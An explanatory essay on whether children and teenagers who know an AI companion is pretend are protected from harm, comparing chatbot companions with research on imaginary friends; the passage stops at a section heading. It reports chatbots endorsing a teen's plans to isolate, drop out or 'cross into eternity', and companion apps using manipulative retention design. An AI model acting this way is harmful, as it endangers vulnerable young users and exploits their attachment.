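# Do young users know that an AI companion is pretend, and does knowing protect them from harm?

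## What the question is and why it is asked

An AI companion is a chatbot that somebody uses for friendship, comfort, romance or role-play. Companies such as Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and CHAI sell chatbots for this purpose, with characters that users can talk to at any hour. A general assistant such as ChatGPT also becomes a companion when a teenager starts telling it about her day.

AACAP's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a fact sheet for parents from the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, describes how AI companions work and why teenagers use them. The user types or speaks, and the program replies in a way that can feel like talking to a helpful friend. Most users give their companion a name, a voice or a whole identity, and the program can use past conversations to make later ones more personal. Teenagers use these programs to get help with schoolwork, feel less lonely, get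 emotional support, rehearse conversations and explore romantic or sexual topics.

General assistants reach far more teenagers than the specialist apps. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers, 59% said they had used ChatGPT and 9% said they had used Character.AI, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*.

### How many young people use one

The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published the widest recent survey in November 2026. They questioned 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between late May and late August (*New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate*, 2026). *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion, while 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had looked up information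 with it. In most countries, companion users were more likely to give the relationship a medium rating than a high or a low one, though almost half of the Australian users rated theirs highly, compared with only 12% of the Polish users. Companion users also reported more loneliness, but the survey cannot establish why. Gallup recruited people online without random sampling in 14 of the 16 countries, so the 33% is only a rough estimate for young people in those countries.

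Gallup's youngest respondents were 15. The best figures for younger children are American. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens*. The organisation advises families on media and has long criticised AI companions, but its survey questions were straightforward.

| | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used an AI chatbot | 58% | 71% | 77% |
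| Discuss feelings or personal problems with AI (of those who use AI) | 29% | 39% | 48% |
| Practise conversations or social skills with AI (of those who use AI) | 35% | 40% | 50% |

Since 81% of 9-to-12-year-olds use AI in some form, the 29% in the second row is about 23% of all children that age. The same calculation gives about 35% at 13 to 15 and 44% at 16 to 17. Talking to a chatbot about a problem once is very different from being friends with it. When asked whom they would go to first about their feelings, 56% of the children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. A smaller group seems closer to what worries people. Among the AI users, 11% agreed that they sometimes feel AI understands them better than most people do, as did 25% of those who had discussed their feelings with it.

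Other estimates for ages 13 to 17 range from 12% to 72%, largely because the surveys asked different questions. In autumn 2025, Pew Research Center asked American teenagers about specific uses and found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice, as reported in *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026). A few months earlier, Common Sense Media had found that 72% had used "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", even once. That definition included ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Only about one in three teenagers in that survey had used a companion for social interaction and relationships, according to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*. The Christian youth organisation Young Life also found a figure of roughly a third among adolescents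 and young adults in 11 countries, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). The two surveys covered different ages and countries and asked different questions, so the agreement is partly luck.

Surveys also depend on what children are willing to report. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026) looked instead at what 3,363 young Americans typed into chatbot apps between January and September 2025, using keystrokes collected by Aura, a parental monitoring app. They grouped the text into one record per user, per app, per day. Most records (62%) contained tool use, such as homework questions. But a quarter of the users had at some point chatted with an AI as they would with a friend, 15% had played out a romance, and 12% had looked for support when sad, anxious or lonely. More than 450 users had treated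 ChatGPT as a friend.

Romantic and sexual role-play were more common among the younger users. Among users under 12, between 6% and 14% of daily records included romantic role-play and between 11% and 19% included sexual role-play. At 16 and 17, the range for either kind was 2% to 8%. These children already use AI apps and have parents who pay for monitoring, so the percentages do not apply to children in general. According to the same researchers, about 20% of the 10-to-12-year-olds Aura tracks use such apps, as do about 10% of the 8-to-9-year-olds.

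The keystroke study lists 20 users younger than 7. Eight of them are recorded as one year old, which the researchers attribute to parents mistyping a birth date or to a shared family device. The figures are therefore good for adolescence (12 to 17), patchy for middle childhood (7 to 11) and nearly worthless for the preschool years (3 to 6).

### The assumption

A good deal of advice assumes that a child who knows a companion is pretend will not be harmed by becoming attached to it, though people rarely say so outright. AACAP lists as a risk that young users may begin to think of companions as real people, and tells parents to help children understand that companions are tools, not real friends. Children and Screens, an organisation that gathers expert advice for parents, warns that children probably need help remembering that a chatbot has no real emotion or empathy. It quotes Andrew Clark,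 a psychiatrist at Boston University, who calls the relationship "a high-tech magic trick". The thought is that a trick loses its hold on someone who knows how it works. Axios' *AI companions* ends with a similar warning that the more human AI feels, the easier it is for children to forget that it isn't.

None of these sources treats knowing that a companion is pretend as enough protection. AACAP wants parents to consider removing companions altogether, and Clark would rather children did not use them. Still, lawmakers have begun requiring chatbots to display notices that the user is talking to an AI, because if the danger comes from forgetting this, reminders should prevent it.

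The assumption also draws support from the comparison of AI companions to imaginary friends. Aura, the company behind the monitoring app, has called AI "the new imaginary friend", Axios reports. Adults have mostly stopped worrying about imaginary friends because they believe the child knows who made the friend up. If an AI companion is the same thing on a phone, a child who knows it is pretend seems to be at little risk.

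But some of a companion's appeal depends on knowing what it is. Anne Maheux, the psychologist who led the keystroke study, told Children and Screens that young adults with an AI friend like that it does not judge them as people do, usually agrees with them, and cannot see what they look like. A teenager who confides in a chatbot because it cannot see her face is not confused about whether it is a person. Teenagers in general do not seem very confused about this either. In Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), the survey behind the 72% figure, 46% of teenagers saw AI companions mainly as tools or programs, while about a third found talking to one at least as satisfying as talking to real-life friends. Those could be two separate groups, so the figures do not refute the assumption, but they make it worth testing.

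### What there is to know

Knowing that an AI companion is pretend involves knowing at least three things. The first is that it is a machine, with no person typing the replies. The second is that it does not have a person's feelings for the user, so it does not miss her between chats or mind when she leaves. The third is that a company controls it and can change its personality, keep the chat logs, raise the price or switch it off. Together these make up awareness of artificiality, or awareness for short.

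A child may understand one part of this without the others. A ten-year-old might correctly tell her father that Luna is an app and that nobody is typing, but refuse to delete it because Luna would be sad. If he asked only whether she knew that Luna wasn't a real person, she would truthfully say yes, and he wouldn't learn that she keeps the app because she believes Luna can feel sad.

That case is invented, and real ones are harder to interpret. One child in the 2026 Common Sense Media survey wrote that ChatGPT can talk to you as in a real conversation, and added, "ChatGPT is my friend." The child used the product's name and presumably knew it was software. We can't tell from one line whether "friend" meant something that cares back or just something pleasant to talk to.

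The second piece is deliberately worded narrowly. A child only has to see that when a companion says "I missed you", this is not evidence that it missed her, as it would be if a friend said it. She can see this without settling whether a machine could have an inner life, which adults argue about.

Parents pay less attention to the third piece, and children's understanding of it looks shaky. In the same survey, 71% of children correctly thought that what they tell a chatbot might be used to train the AI, but only 24% were sure. When shown the statement "AI is responsible for the things it says", 40% thought it was true and 32% knew it was false. Among children who said they knew a lot about how AI works, only slightly more (38%) knew it was false. Most of those who got it wrong would presumably agree that ChatGPT is a computer program, but they have missed that somebody else is responsible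 for what it says. The three beliefs also shift with age, and a five-year-old and a fifteen-year-old are unlikely to be missing the same one.

### Harm through the bond, and other harm

Attachment harm is harm caused by the bond with the companion: dependence, loss of sleep or friendships, guilt about leaving, and grief when the companion changes. Children and Screens reports that Maheux worries attachment takes up the hours a child needs for sleep, exercise and other people, and that social skills then fail to develop or deteriorate. Clark adds that a companion has no needs of its own, so the child gets no practice in looking after anyone.

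What a chatbot says can also harm a user who has no attachment to it. Clark posed as a troubled teenager on ten leading chatbot products and proposed the worst ideas he could think of. Nine of the ten supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact. Four supported dropping out of high school, three supported dating an older teacher, and three supported "crossing into eternity with AI friends". The products gave this bad advice even though the teenager was a fake profile with no attachment to any of them. It is not obvious how knowing that the chatbot was a machine would have helped a real teenager, since people know that a search engine is a machine and still act on bad medical advice they find with it.

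In practice, harms that depend on a child's attachment to a companion overlap with harms that don't. A child who is fond of a companion may take its advice more seriously, but if she spent a month alone in her bedroom, she would lose friends no matter who suggested it. A rough way to separate the two kinds of harm is to ask whether the damage would remain if the child felt nothing for the companion. Sexual material shown to a ten-year-old would still be harmful, while guilt about deleting an app would disappear. Lost sleep could be either kind, since a child can stay up until two for a good story without caring much about the character who tells it.

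Surveys seldom distinguish relying on AI from being emotionally attached to it, so their figures on "dependency" need careful reading. Common Sense Media found that 20% of children who use AI, and 42% of those who use it daily, would find it hard to go a month without it. Much of that difficulty may come from using AI for homework. A pupil who dreads writing essays without AI can depend on it without feeling any real bond with it.

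### What has to be true for awareness to protect

With the terms fixed, the assumption comes apart into three claims:

1. Young users have awareness, meaning all three pieces of it, and have it while they are chatting as well as when an adult asks.
2. Awareness changes the bond. What the child knows affects how she feels about the companion and how she treats it.
3. The bond causes harm only through false belief, so that a bond without illusions is a safe one.

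All three claims have to hold. Most obviously, a child who doesn't know the companion is pretend can't be protected by knowing. The second claim fails if a child knows but still feels guilty when she closes the app, in the way that people cry at films they know are acted. The third is the one people most often leave unsaid. It would be unnecessary if knowing stopped children from bonding at all, because the effects of a bond would then not matter. But the usual assumption is that a child can be fond of the companion, as she might be of a character in a book, and that the fondness is harmless as long as she knows the companion is pretend.

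Pilyoung Kim, who directs the Center for Brain, AI and Child, described to Axios a worst-case scenario in which a child with suicidal thoughts talks to an AI companion instead of a loving person or a therapist. This scenario challenges the third claim. The child might believe the companion cares for her, but she might equally know that it doesn't and prefer it because it is available at three in the morning and will not tell her mother.

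The claims can also hold for some harms and fail for others. Feeling guilty about abandoning a companion seems to require believing that it can suffer from being left, but a habit of talking to it until dawn doesn't seem to require any belief about it. The remedy depends on which claim is false. If young users don't know that a companion is pretend, the remedy is to teach them and to provide chatbots that accurately disclose what they are. If they know and this doesn't weaken their attachment, more reminders will do little. If the attachment can harm even users who know the companion is pretend, they need something else, such as a companion that doesn't press them to stay when they say goodnight.

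## What children know about their imaginary companions

Comparing AI companions to imaginary friends is reassuring only if children know their imaginary friends are pretend and come to no harm from having them. Psychologists have studied both questions, the second far more than the first, but none of this research involved chatbots.

Much of the research on children's imaginary companions comes from the laboratory of Marjorie Taylor, a psychologist at the University of Oregon. She uses the term "imaginary companion" for a character that a child invents and regularly plays with or talks about. The companion may be invisible, or it may be a toy with a personality, like Hobbes the tiger in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*.

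### How common they are

*The characteristics and correlates of fantasy in school-age children* (Taylor, Carlson and colleagues, 2004) found that about 65% of American children have had an imaginary companion by age 7. The researchers interviewed 152 three- and four-year-olds, questioned the parents separately, and repeated the interviews three years later with 100 of the same children. A child counted as having a companion if she said she had one and could describe it. If the companion was a toy, she also had to mention something psychological about it, such as "She is nice to me", according to the University of Washington, where Carlson worked.

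The 65% figure includes all children who had ever had an imaginary companion. When asked about current companions, 28% of the preschoolers and 31% of the older children had one. The 65% also includes companions based on toys. *Imaginary Companions* (Taylor and Mottweiler, 2008) reports that the figure falls to 37% when only invisible friends are counted.

Children may have invented some of these friends during the interview. They sometimes do this when an adult asks, so Taylor checks their stories with parents, according to Science Friday's *The Truth About Imaginary Friends*. But 27% of the children in the 2004 study described a friend their parents did not know about, and parents can't confirm those friends.

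Rates of imaginary companions vary a lot between countries, especially for invisible friends. Davis, Fernyhough and colleagues (2026) asked 291 British and Chinese adults whether they had had a companion as children (*A cross-national study examining imaginary companions and face pareidolia*). They recruited mostly online and relied on participants' memories, so the rates are rough, but the British and Chinese rates for invisible friends differ widely.

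| | Any companion | Invisible companion |
|---|---|---|
| American children, by age 7 | 65% | 37% |
| British adults, recalling childhood | 56% | 30% |
| Chinese adults, recalling childhood | 39% | 8% |

*Prevalence of Imaginary Companions in Children* (Moriguchi and Todo, 2018) pooled studies of children under 12 and found that invisible friends were less common in Japan than in Western countries, though imaginary companions overall were about as common. *Reconceptualizing Imaginary Friends* (Adams, Stanford and Singh, 2022) reports that the psychologist J. Bradley Wigger found companions among 21% of 443 children aged 4 to 8 in four other countries, ranging from 5% in Nepal to 34% in the Dominican Republic.

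### What children tell interviewers

Taylor and Mottweiler checked the transcripts of interviews with 86 children who had invisible friends for signs of confusion about whether the friends were real. One child seemed to think the friend was real. Two more were unclear ("Sometimes he turns real and he talks real so everybody can hear him"). The other 83, or 97%, showed no confusion.

In about 40% of the laboratory's interviews, children said without prompting that the friend was pretend, often while answering a question about something else. When an interviewer asked a four-year-old how she had met her friend, she replied, "I didn't. I made it up." A five-year-old boy explained where his friend went when they were not together: "He goes into my head." Taylor told Science Friday that many children stop to make sure she understands that the friend is "just a pretend little girl".

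An earlier experiment shows why interviewers need remarks like these. In *A Developmental Investigation of Children's Imaginary Companions*, Taylor, Cartwright and Carlson (1993) brought 12 four-year-olds with imaginary companions and 15 without into the laboratory. Using a toy phone, the children with companions invited them over, and the others pretended to invite a real friend. One child's companion came with an imaginary father, which left them a chair short, and another's needed eight minutes to travel across town. The experimenter then asked whether the child could see and touch the friend, and whether she herself could.

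Children answered these questions as part of the game, so an adult who took their answers as beliefs would have been mistaken. Eleven of the 12 children with companions said yes to at least one question, but so did 10 of the 13 children who were pretending that a real friend had come (two others had refused to play). The children in this second group plainly knew that the friend was somewhere else, and many had needed coaxing to pretend at all. Four of the children with companions also told the experimenter that their companion was pretend ("she's not here for real"), even though they had said yes to seeing or touching it.

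About seven months later, the researchers tested whether children with companions were worse in general at telling fantasy from reality. The comparison now included 12 children with companions, three of them new, and 14 without. In one task, each child saw drawings of two boys, one with a real cookie and one pretending to have a cookie, and was asked which boy could eat it, touch it or save it for tomorrow. Children with companions averaged 3.4 correct answers out of 5, and the others averaged 2.9. In another task, children judged whether pictured events, such as a pig playing a banjo or a bear catching a fish, could happen in real life. The groups did not differ reliably on either task.

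With groups this small, the study could have detected only a large difference. Across the groups, children answered 64% of the cookie questions correctly, compared with 33% expected from guessing and 86% for four-year-olds in an earlier study. The safe conclusion is that children with companions are not much worse than other four-year-olds, who still sometimes get these questions wrong.

These children were often wrong about whether other characters were real. According to their parents, 26 of the 27 children in the original sample believed that Santa Claus was very real, and about half firmly believed in a cartoon or film character such as Batman. A child could still be right about an invisible friend, probably because she made up the friend herself, whereas adults told her that Santa was real. If so, a child can know that her imaginary companion is pretend without being good at spotting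 pretence in general, and she might not recognise it in a character that somebody else made.

### Problems with the evidence

The interviewers told children that imaginary companions are pretend before asking whether they had any. In 1993, the experimenter explained that some friends are real, like the children at school, and that "Pretend friends are ones that are make believe, that you pretend are real." A child who thought her friend was real ought to say she had no pretend friend, so the researchers might never hear about the friend.

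This nearly happened with the youngest child in the study, aged three years and nine months, who said no. A parent had already mentioned a companion named Bla-Bla, so the experimenter asked about it by name, and the child immediately answered, "Bla-Bla is my friend." The child may have misunderstood the first question, but a child who believed Bla-Bla was real would have answered the same way.

The wording also weakens the unprompted remarks, since a child who tells an interviewer that her friend is "just pretend" may be repeating the interviewer's word. In an example from Taylor and Mottweiler, a five-year-old describes her house ghost, George, as pretend only after an adult has asked her whether he is pretend or real. Answers like "I just made him up in my head" are better evidence, because they add something that wasn't in the question. Later researchers kept similar introductions. The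 interviewer in *Children with Imaginary Companions Focus on Mental Characteristics* used almost the same sentence, and the one in *My Neighbor*, a Japanese experiment, called such friends "imaginary".

Taylor and Mottweiler counted 83 of the 86 children as knowing that their companions were pretend because nothing those children said suggested confusion. No one tested their understanding directly. If the children volunteered remarks on the subject at the usual rate of 40%, about 50 of the 86 never mentioned it.

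Adams and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. In a 1999 book, Taylor proposed that a companion counts as imaginary only if the child believes it is imaginary. Applied strictly, this would mean that children know by definition. Researchers evidently don't apply it strictly, since the 86 included a child who thought her friend was real, but it is an odd criterion to use when studying whether children know.

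It also fits some cultures badly. When Antonia Mills set out to compare American imaginary companions with Indian ones, adults in India told her that children there had no need to invent friends. The children did talk to invisible companions, but the adults regarded these as spirits or as people from the child's past life. Western studies include similar cases. In a British study, an 11-year-old girl described her companion as the spirit of her grandmother, who had died when the girl was four. Taylor and Mottweiler acknowledge that their own interviewees came mainly from white, middle-class American families, and that hardly anyone outside their laboratory had studied what children believe about their companions.

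*The ability of children with imaginary companions to differentiate between fantasy and reality* (Bouldin and Pratt, 2001) reports the one experiment that seems to contradict these findings. Bouldin and Pratt asked 80 children aged 4 to 8 to describe a monster, then unexpectedly projected a monster-shaped silhouette into the room. More of the children with companions thought that an imaginary creature could appear in reality. Some children without companions thought so too, and Bouldin and Pratt attributed the result to how credulous each child was. That explanation still means that the children with companions were more credulous on average. But the children had just seen a shadow that they had not made and could not explain, which is very different from playing with a friend they had invented.

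Taylor and Mottweiler are probably right that the children they interviewed knew their friends were imaginary. The children talked at length about their friends' homes, habits and tempers, so any real confusion had many chances to show. But the evidence is fairly narrow, since most of it concerns whether the child thinks the friend exists. One child in the 1993 study insisted that the family leave the television on when everyone went out, so that the companion would not be lonely or bored. The child may have been pretending about the loneliness too, but questions about seeing and touching can't settle that. A parent faces the same uncertainty when a ten-year-old won't delete an app for fear of making it sad.

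### Companions that disobey

Many imaginary companions are difficult, although adults tend to assume that an invented friend will be an easy one. Children complain that their companions talk too loudly, refuse to share and won't leave when told to. One child told researchers in Taylor's laboratory, "She hits me on the head and puts yogurt in my hair." Some companions stay away when the child wants them. A man who had two invisible friends between the ages of three and five remembered that Hood was always around to play, while Bing, who was cleverer and funnier, was often too busy. He and Hood used to wonder what Bing was doing that day, and he remembered longing for Bing.

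A child who can't control her imaginary companion may still know that she invented it. Fiction writers also experience their characters as independent, without believing that they exist. Taylor, Hodges and Kohanyi (2003) interviewed 50 fiction writers for *The Illusion of Independent Agency*, and 92% reported at least some experience of a character as having thoughts, words or actions of its own. Famous authors have described the same thing. J. K. Rowling tried to turn Harry Potter into a girl and found it was too late. Enid Blyton laughed at jokes her characters made and felt that she could never have thought of them herself.

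Taylor and colleagues suggest that the illusion comes from practice. Experienced drivers can hold a conversation at rush hour because driving has become automatic. Someone who imagines the same character every day may likewise stop noticing the work of making up what the character does, and feel that she is listening to the character's words. If so, the illusion should grow with experience, and the published writers did report it more often and in more detail than the unpublished ones. But this is only a correlation, and people with unusually vivid imaginations may be more likely to get published. The writers as a group also scored above the norm for dissociation, so they are an imperfect guide to ordinary children.

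Not every child feels that an imaginary companion acts on its own, and some seem to enjoy a companion because it does as it is told. Taylor and colleagues raise the possibility, which they do not present as a finding, that children who do have this feeling still know where the friend came from. This is plausible because children who complain in interviews about bossy friends also explain that the friends are pretend. If so, a companion can surprise and defy a child without misleading her about what it is, at least when she made it up herself.

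### How these children turn out

Researchers no longer see imaginary companions as a sign of loneliness or oncoming mental illness, as parents and psychologists once did, according to *Imaginary Companions, Inner Speech, and Auditory Verbal Hallucinations*. Taylor and Mottweiler describe young children with companions as less shy and more outgoing than others, and better at understanding other people. Taylor told Science Friday that the differences are small. They are also correlations, which may arise because sociable children invent friends for company.

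Evidence on adolescents is thinner and more mixed. The psychologist Inge Seiffge-Krenke found in 1997 that teenagers with imaginary companions had as many friends as other teenagers, and equally close ones, according to *The Validation of the Free Fantasy Questionnaire for Children and Adolescents*. Her earlier paper, *Close friendship and imaginary companions in adolescence* (1993), reported that adolescents prefer a close real friend to an imaginary one.

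Taylor, Hulette and Dishion (2010), in *Longitudinal outcomes of young high risk adolescents*, studied middle-school children who seemed likely to get into trouble. Thirteen had an imaginary companion at the time, 31 had had one in the past and 108 had never had one. The 13 coped with problems in more positive ways than the others, but they were less popular with their classmates, and their parents reported more problem behaviour. At the end of high school, however, the children who had had companions in middle school were better adjusted. Because that group was so small, one or two children could have changed the result.

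A larger survey is less encouraging. Of 850 mentally healthy adolescents in *Childhood imaginary companionship and mental health in adolescence* (1999), 17.6% remembered having had an invisible companion. They reported more distress and less control over their emotions than the others, had stayed attached to comfort objects for longer, and coped with stress less maturely. But by Taylor's figure, 37% of children have had an invisible friend by age 7, so many of the other adolescents had probably had one and forgotten it. Children can forget within two years of losing interest. Taylor's own daughter has no memory of Michael Rose, a boy she invented at three. Those who do remember may be the ones who relied on a companion during a difficult time.

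The same caution applies to *Adult report of childhood imaginary companions and adversity* (Davis, Webster and colleagues, 2019). Adults who recalled a companion reported more hallucination-like experiences, but no more of the other early symptoms of psychosis. Childhood adversity mediated the link with hallucination-like experiences, meaning that it statistically accounted for at least part of it.

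### Is it the knowledge that protects them?

Most children with imaginary companions know that the companions are pretend, and most do fine, but this doesn't show that they do fine because they know. Testing that would mean comparing children who know with children who don't, and there are almost none who don't. Three unclear cases out of 86 are too few for a comparison, and Taylor's definition would exclude them anyway.

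Mills compared American children who had imaginary companions with Indian children who said they remembered a past life, and who presumably did not think they were making it up. According to Davis and colleagues, the two groups did not differ significantly in when they first spoke of the experience, how long it lasted or how suggestible they were. None of these measures harm, and remembering a past life is not the same as having an imaginary friend. Still, the experience seems to have developed similarly whatever the child believed about it. A British girl who believed her companion was her grandmother's spirit said that sharing her problems with it helped her to understand them and to relax. Hers is only one case, but she seems to have benefited without thinking she had invented her companion.

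The play itself may explain the good record. Gleason (2017), in *The psychological significance of play with imaginary companions in early childhood*, argues that it lets children rehearse relationships. An imaginary companion can't give the immediate feedback that a real playmate would, so a child can try out a quarrel or a reconciliation without losing a friend. The child also has to supply both sides, which plausibly exercises her understanding of other people. For Gleason's explanation to hold, the child must be doing the imagining, but she doesn't have to keep in mind that the friend is unreal.

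Both findings could arise because the child invented her friend. She knows it is pretend because she made it up, and for the same reason it has no wishes or plans except those she gives it. If so, she is safe because she invented the friend, not because she knows it is pretend. A child who knew that a character was pretend but did not control it might not be safe.

Control also affects how these friendships end. Carlson says children drop imaginary companions much as they drop toys, forgetting them, replacing them or moving on to real friends who meet some of the same needs. One boy in the 1993 study described a companion named Tompy. When Taylor and colleagues asked about Tompy some months later, the boy explained that Tompy had been a good friend but was defective and had died. The boy would only talk about his new companion, a small mouse named Gadget.

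## How an AI companion differs from an imaginary friend

People who liken AI companions to imaginary friends expect them to turn out just as well. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) calls AI companions "a natural extension of what's always been" and groups them with imaginary friends, fandom and literary erotica. It argues that anyone who worries about teenagers lost in imaginary worlds should also condemn Beatlemania and Harry Potter.

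The comparison holds only if AI companions share whatever makes imaginary friends safe. If imaginary friends are safe because the child invented and controls them, rather than because she knows they are pretend, AI companions may lack that protection.

### How much of it is pretend

Everything about an imaginary friend is make-believe, including its voice, opinions and advice, and a child who understands this has little left to find out. With a chatbot, only the person is pretend. The chatbot itself is a real commercial product that runs on a company's computers and produces real sentences that a child can act on.

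Knowing that a friend is pretend protects a child much less when the friend is a chatbot. A child whose imaginary friend tells her to skip school came up with the idea herself, but a chatbot may suggest it when she had never thought of it. She can then follow the suggestion without believing the character is real.

Severson and Carlson (2010) raised a similar problem about robots, asking whether children who treat a robot socially believe it is alive or only act as if it were. They also discussed the suggestion that such robots belong to a new category. The question of what the child believes rarely arises with imaginary friends, because there is no physical object for the child to mistake for a living thing.

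### Who writes the character

Children with imaginary companions say openly that the companion is their own invention. One told Taylor and Mottweiler, "I can pretend he's whatever I want him to be." A five-year-old, asked how she got her friend to appear, said, "I just make him show up." Even when an imaginary friend disobeys, the child is making up the disobedience.

Children can write AI characters too, but only in part. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 76 children aged 7 to 9 used a tool to turn a favourite toy into a chatbot. Each child wrote the toy's job, personality and rules, and then talked to it. The model roughly followed those instructions and made up everything else. One child decided that a toy shark worked at the Krusty Krab, the restaurant in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. When the child asked where the owner, Mr Krabs, was, the chatbot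 said he was probably in his office, counting his treasure. With an imaginary shark, the child would have had to make up that answer.

Thirty of the children got replies that clashed with what they had set up or asked for, 58 times in all. In 36 of these cases, the toy had lost track of something or contradicted its own identity. The children nearly always tried to correct the toy by talking to it. One said, "Your name is Will," and later checked by asking, "What's your name?" Only three changed the settings. One of them had made the toy a fisherman, but when the child asked whether it was one, the toy said no. The child rewrote the toy's purpose and asked, "What about now?" The toy still got it wrong, so the child rewrote the purpose again.

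The tool ran on a small language model, and the teachers had it insert deliberate factual errors for one lesson, so a current commercial companion would probably make fewer mistakes. But a better model still makes up any details the child leaves out, and makes them more convincing.

### Who can change it, and who profits

The company that runs an AI companion can take it away from the user, whereas only the boy who invented Tompy could have taken Tompy away. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, a user named Mike lost Anne, the character he had created on it. He said he felt he was losing the love of his life, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. That may well have been the right decision, but the young users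 who had written many of those characters could not overrule it.

Memory also works differently. An imaginary friend remembers whatever the child remembers, and Taylor and Mottweiler note that children can talk to one about traumatic events in the family and "know that their secrets are safe". The company behind a chatbot holds the chat history, and Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) point out in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* that users can't count on the company to keep the chats they value or erase the ones they delete.

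Nobody makes money from an imaginary friend, but AI companions are commercial products, and Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that they turn intimacy into a commodity through emotionally manipulative design. Toy makers and television studios also profit from children's affections, but a shop earns nothing more from a stuffed rabbit after selling it, however long the child keeps it. A subscription app earns money for as long as the user stays. Character.AI sends users emails from characters they haven't tried, to get them to explore more of its library, according to Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*.

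### What makes a companion seem to care back

Namvarpour and colleagues use the term "perceived reciprocity" for a user's sense that a companion gives something back. They propose that it has three components:

1. **Contingent communication:** the replies fit what this user has just said and seems to need.
2. **Relational continuity:** the two have a shared past, so today's conversation seems to carry on from yesterday's.
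3. **Perceived subjectivity:** there appears to be someone there, with a stable name, a manner of speaking, preferences and apparent concern for the user.

None of this requires the machine to feel anything. The researchers developed the idea from Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers, and they offer it as a way to study these relationships. They don't claim that perceived reciprocity alone causes dependence.

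Characters in books and films can have rich personalities but can't answer a particular reader or viewer. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, could answer but had no lasting biography or long shared history with anyone. We can also ask whether a child's other companions can answer the child, and whether they have a lasting personality and a history with the child.

| | Replies that fit the child | A shared past | Someone there |
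|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary friend | Yes, made up by the child | Yes, in the child's memory | Yes, imagined by the child |
| Television character | No | Only on the viewer's side | Yes, from writers and actors |
| Stuffed toy | Only if the child makes them up | Only in the child's memory | Only if the child imagines it |
| AI companion | Yes, generated by the model | Yes, but with gaps, and the company controls it | Yes, from the model, the company and sometimes the user |

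An imaginary friend has all three components, and young children seem to experience it that way. In a 2006 study, Gleason and Hohmann asked four- and five-year-olds how much companionship, affection and loyalty they got from different friends. The children rated imaginary companions about as highly as real friends who liked them back, and more highly than classmates whose friendship was one-sided (described in Aguiar, 2016, *Biological, Psychological, and Social Properties Children and Adults Attribute to Virtual Agents*).

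Perceived reciprocity can't be harmful in itself, or imaginary friends would be linked to more harm. An AI companion differs from an imaginary friend because its replies come from outside the child's imagination. With an imaginary friend, a child has to make up both sides of the conversation, so it stops when she gets tired or bored. This probably limits how much time she spends with the friend. A chatbot keeps replying, even at two in the morning, with hardly any effort on her part.

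Imagination researchers have disagreed about whether video-game characters count as imaginary companions. Gleason argued in 2013 that they should. Aguiar objects that some game characters respond in ways the child doesn't control, which makes the exchange partly real. That objection applies far more strongly to a modern chatbot than to any game character of that time.

### The virtual dog and the stuffed dog

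Aguiar and Marjorie Taylor compared a responsive character with an ordinary toy in two small experiments published in 2015. They introduced children to two pugs, a stuffed animal called Stuffy and a virtual dog called iPuppy, which wagged its tail, got dirty and licked the screen in the handheld console game *Nintendogs*. The children petted, fed and brushed both dogs. Then they watched a video of a child who owned the same two dogs and said things like "He protects me", and guessed which dog the child meant.

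In the first experiment, 16 children aged 4 to 6 could choose one dog or say that it might be either. They often said it might be either, and clearly favored one dog only when asked about hugging the dog and sleeping with it at night. In both cases they chose Stuffy. In the second experiment, 33 children aged about 5 and 6 had to choose one dog.

- **Mostly Stuffy:** hugging him makes me feel safe (27 to 6), I like to sleep with him (27 to 5), he protects me (25 to 8), I love him (24 to 9), he keeps me company when I am lonely (23 to 10).
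- **Mostly iPuppy:** he always wants to play (26 to 7), he makes me laugh (24 to 8), he entertains me (24 to 9), I play with him every chance I get (23 to 9).

The other 16 statements split fairly evenly, including "He's a really good friend" and "I tell him my secrets". With 25 statements, chance alone could produce a split like the one on loneliness, but the results for hugging and sleeping are too lopsided to be chance. They may only reflect that a stuffed dog is softer than a games console. The result for love is harder to dismiss, because 25 of the 33 children asked to play with iPuppy when given the choice. They found the virtual dog more fun but still guessed that the other child loved the stuffed one.

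Aguiar later showed 30 children aged 5 to 8 pictures of a doll and of a virtual child from a video game. The children thought the doll offered more love and companionship and was better for sharing private thoughts. A toy that can't respond can also help children. After the 2006 war between Israel and Lebanon, researchers gave stuffed dogs to some of the Israeli children who had been living in temporary camps, explaining that the dog was far from home and needed looking after. Three weeks later, those children had fewer and milder symptoms of stress.

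Aguiar and Taylor suspected that children might find it harder to form a personal relationship with a virtual pet because it is programmed with a fixed set of behaviours and commands. This was a sensible guess in 2015. But unlike iPuppy, which couldn't talk, a chatbot can talk about almost anything, so the children's preference for Stuffy is weak evidence of what they would choose today.

Their related worry about who does the imagining has held up better. When Kahn and colleagues gave preschoolers AIBO, a robotic dog made by Sony, and a stuffed dog, the children answered questions about the two in much the same way. But Aguiar reports that they expected AIBO to respond to them, while they moved the stuffed dog and acted out its part themselves. The robot supplied the behavior that the children had to invent for the stuffed dog. Parents in *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's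 Pretend Play* (2026) hoped that AI could support pretend play without taking the imagining away from the child. The AIBO result suggests that this would be hard, though it comes from a robot that couldn't hold a conversation or follow a story.

### When the user is the author

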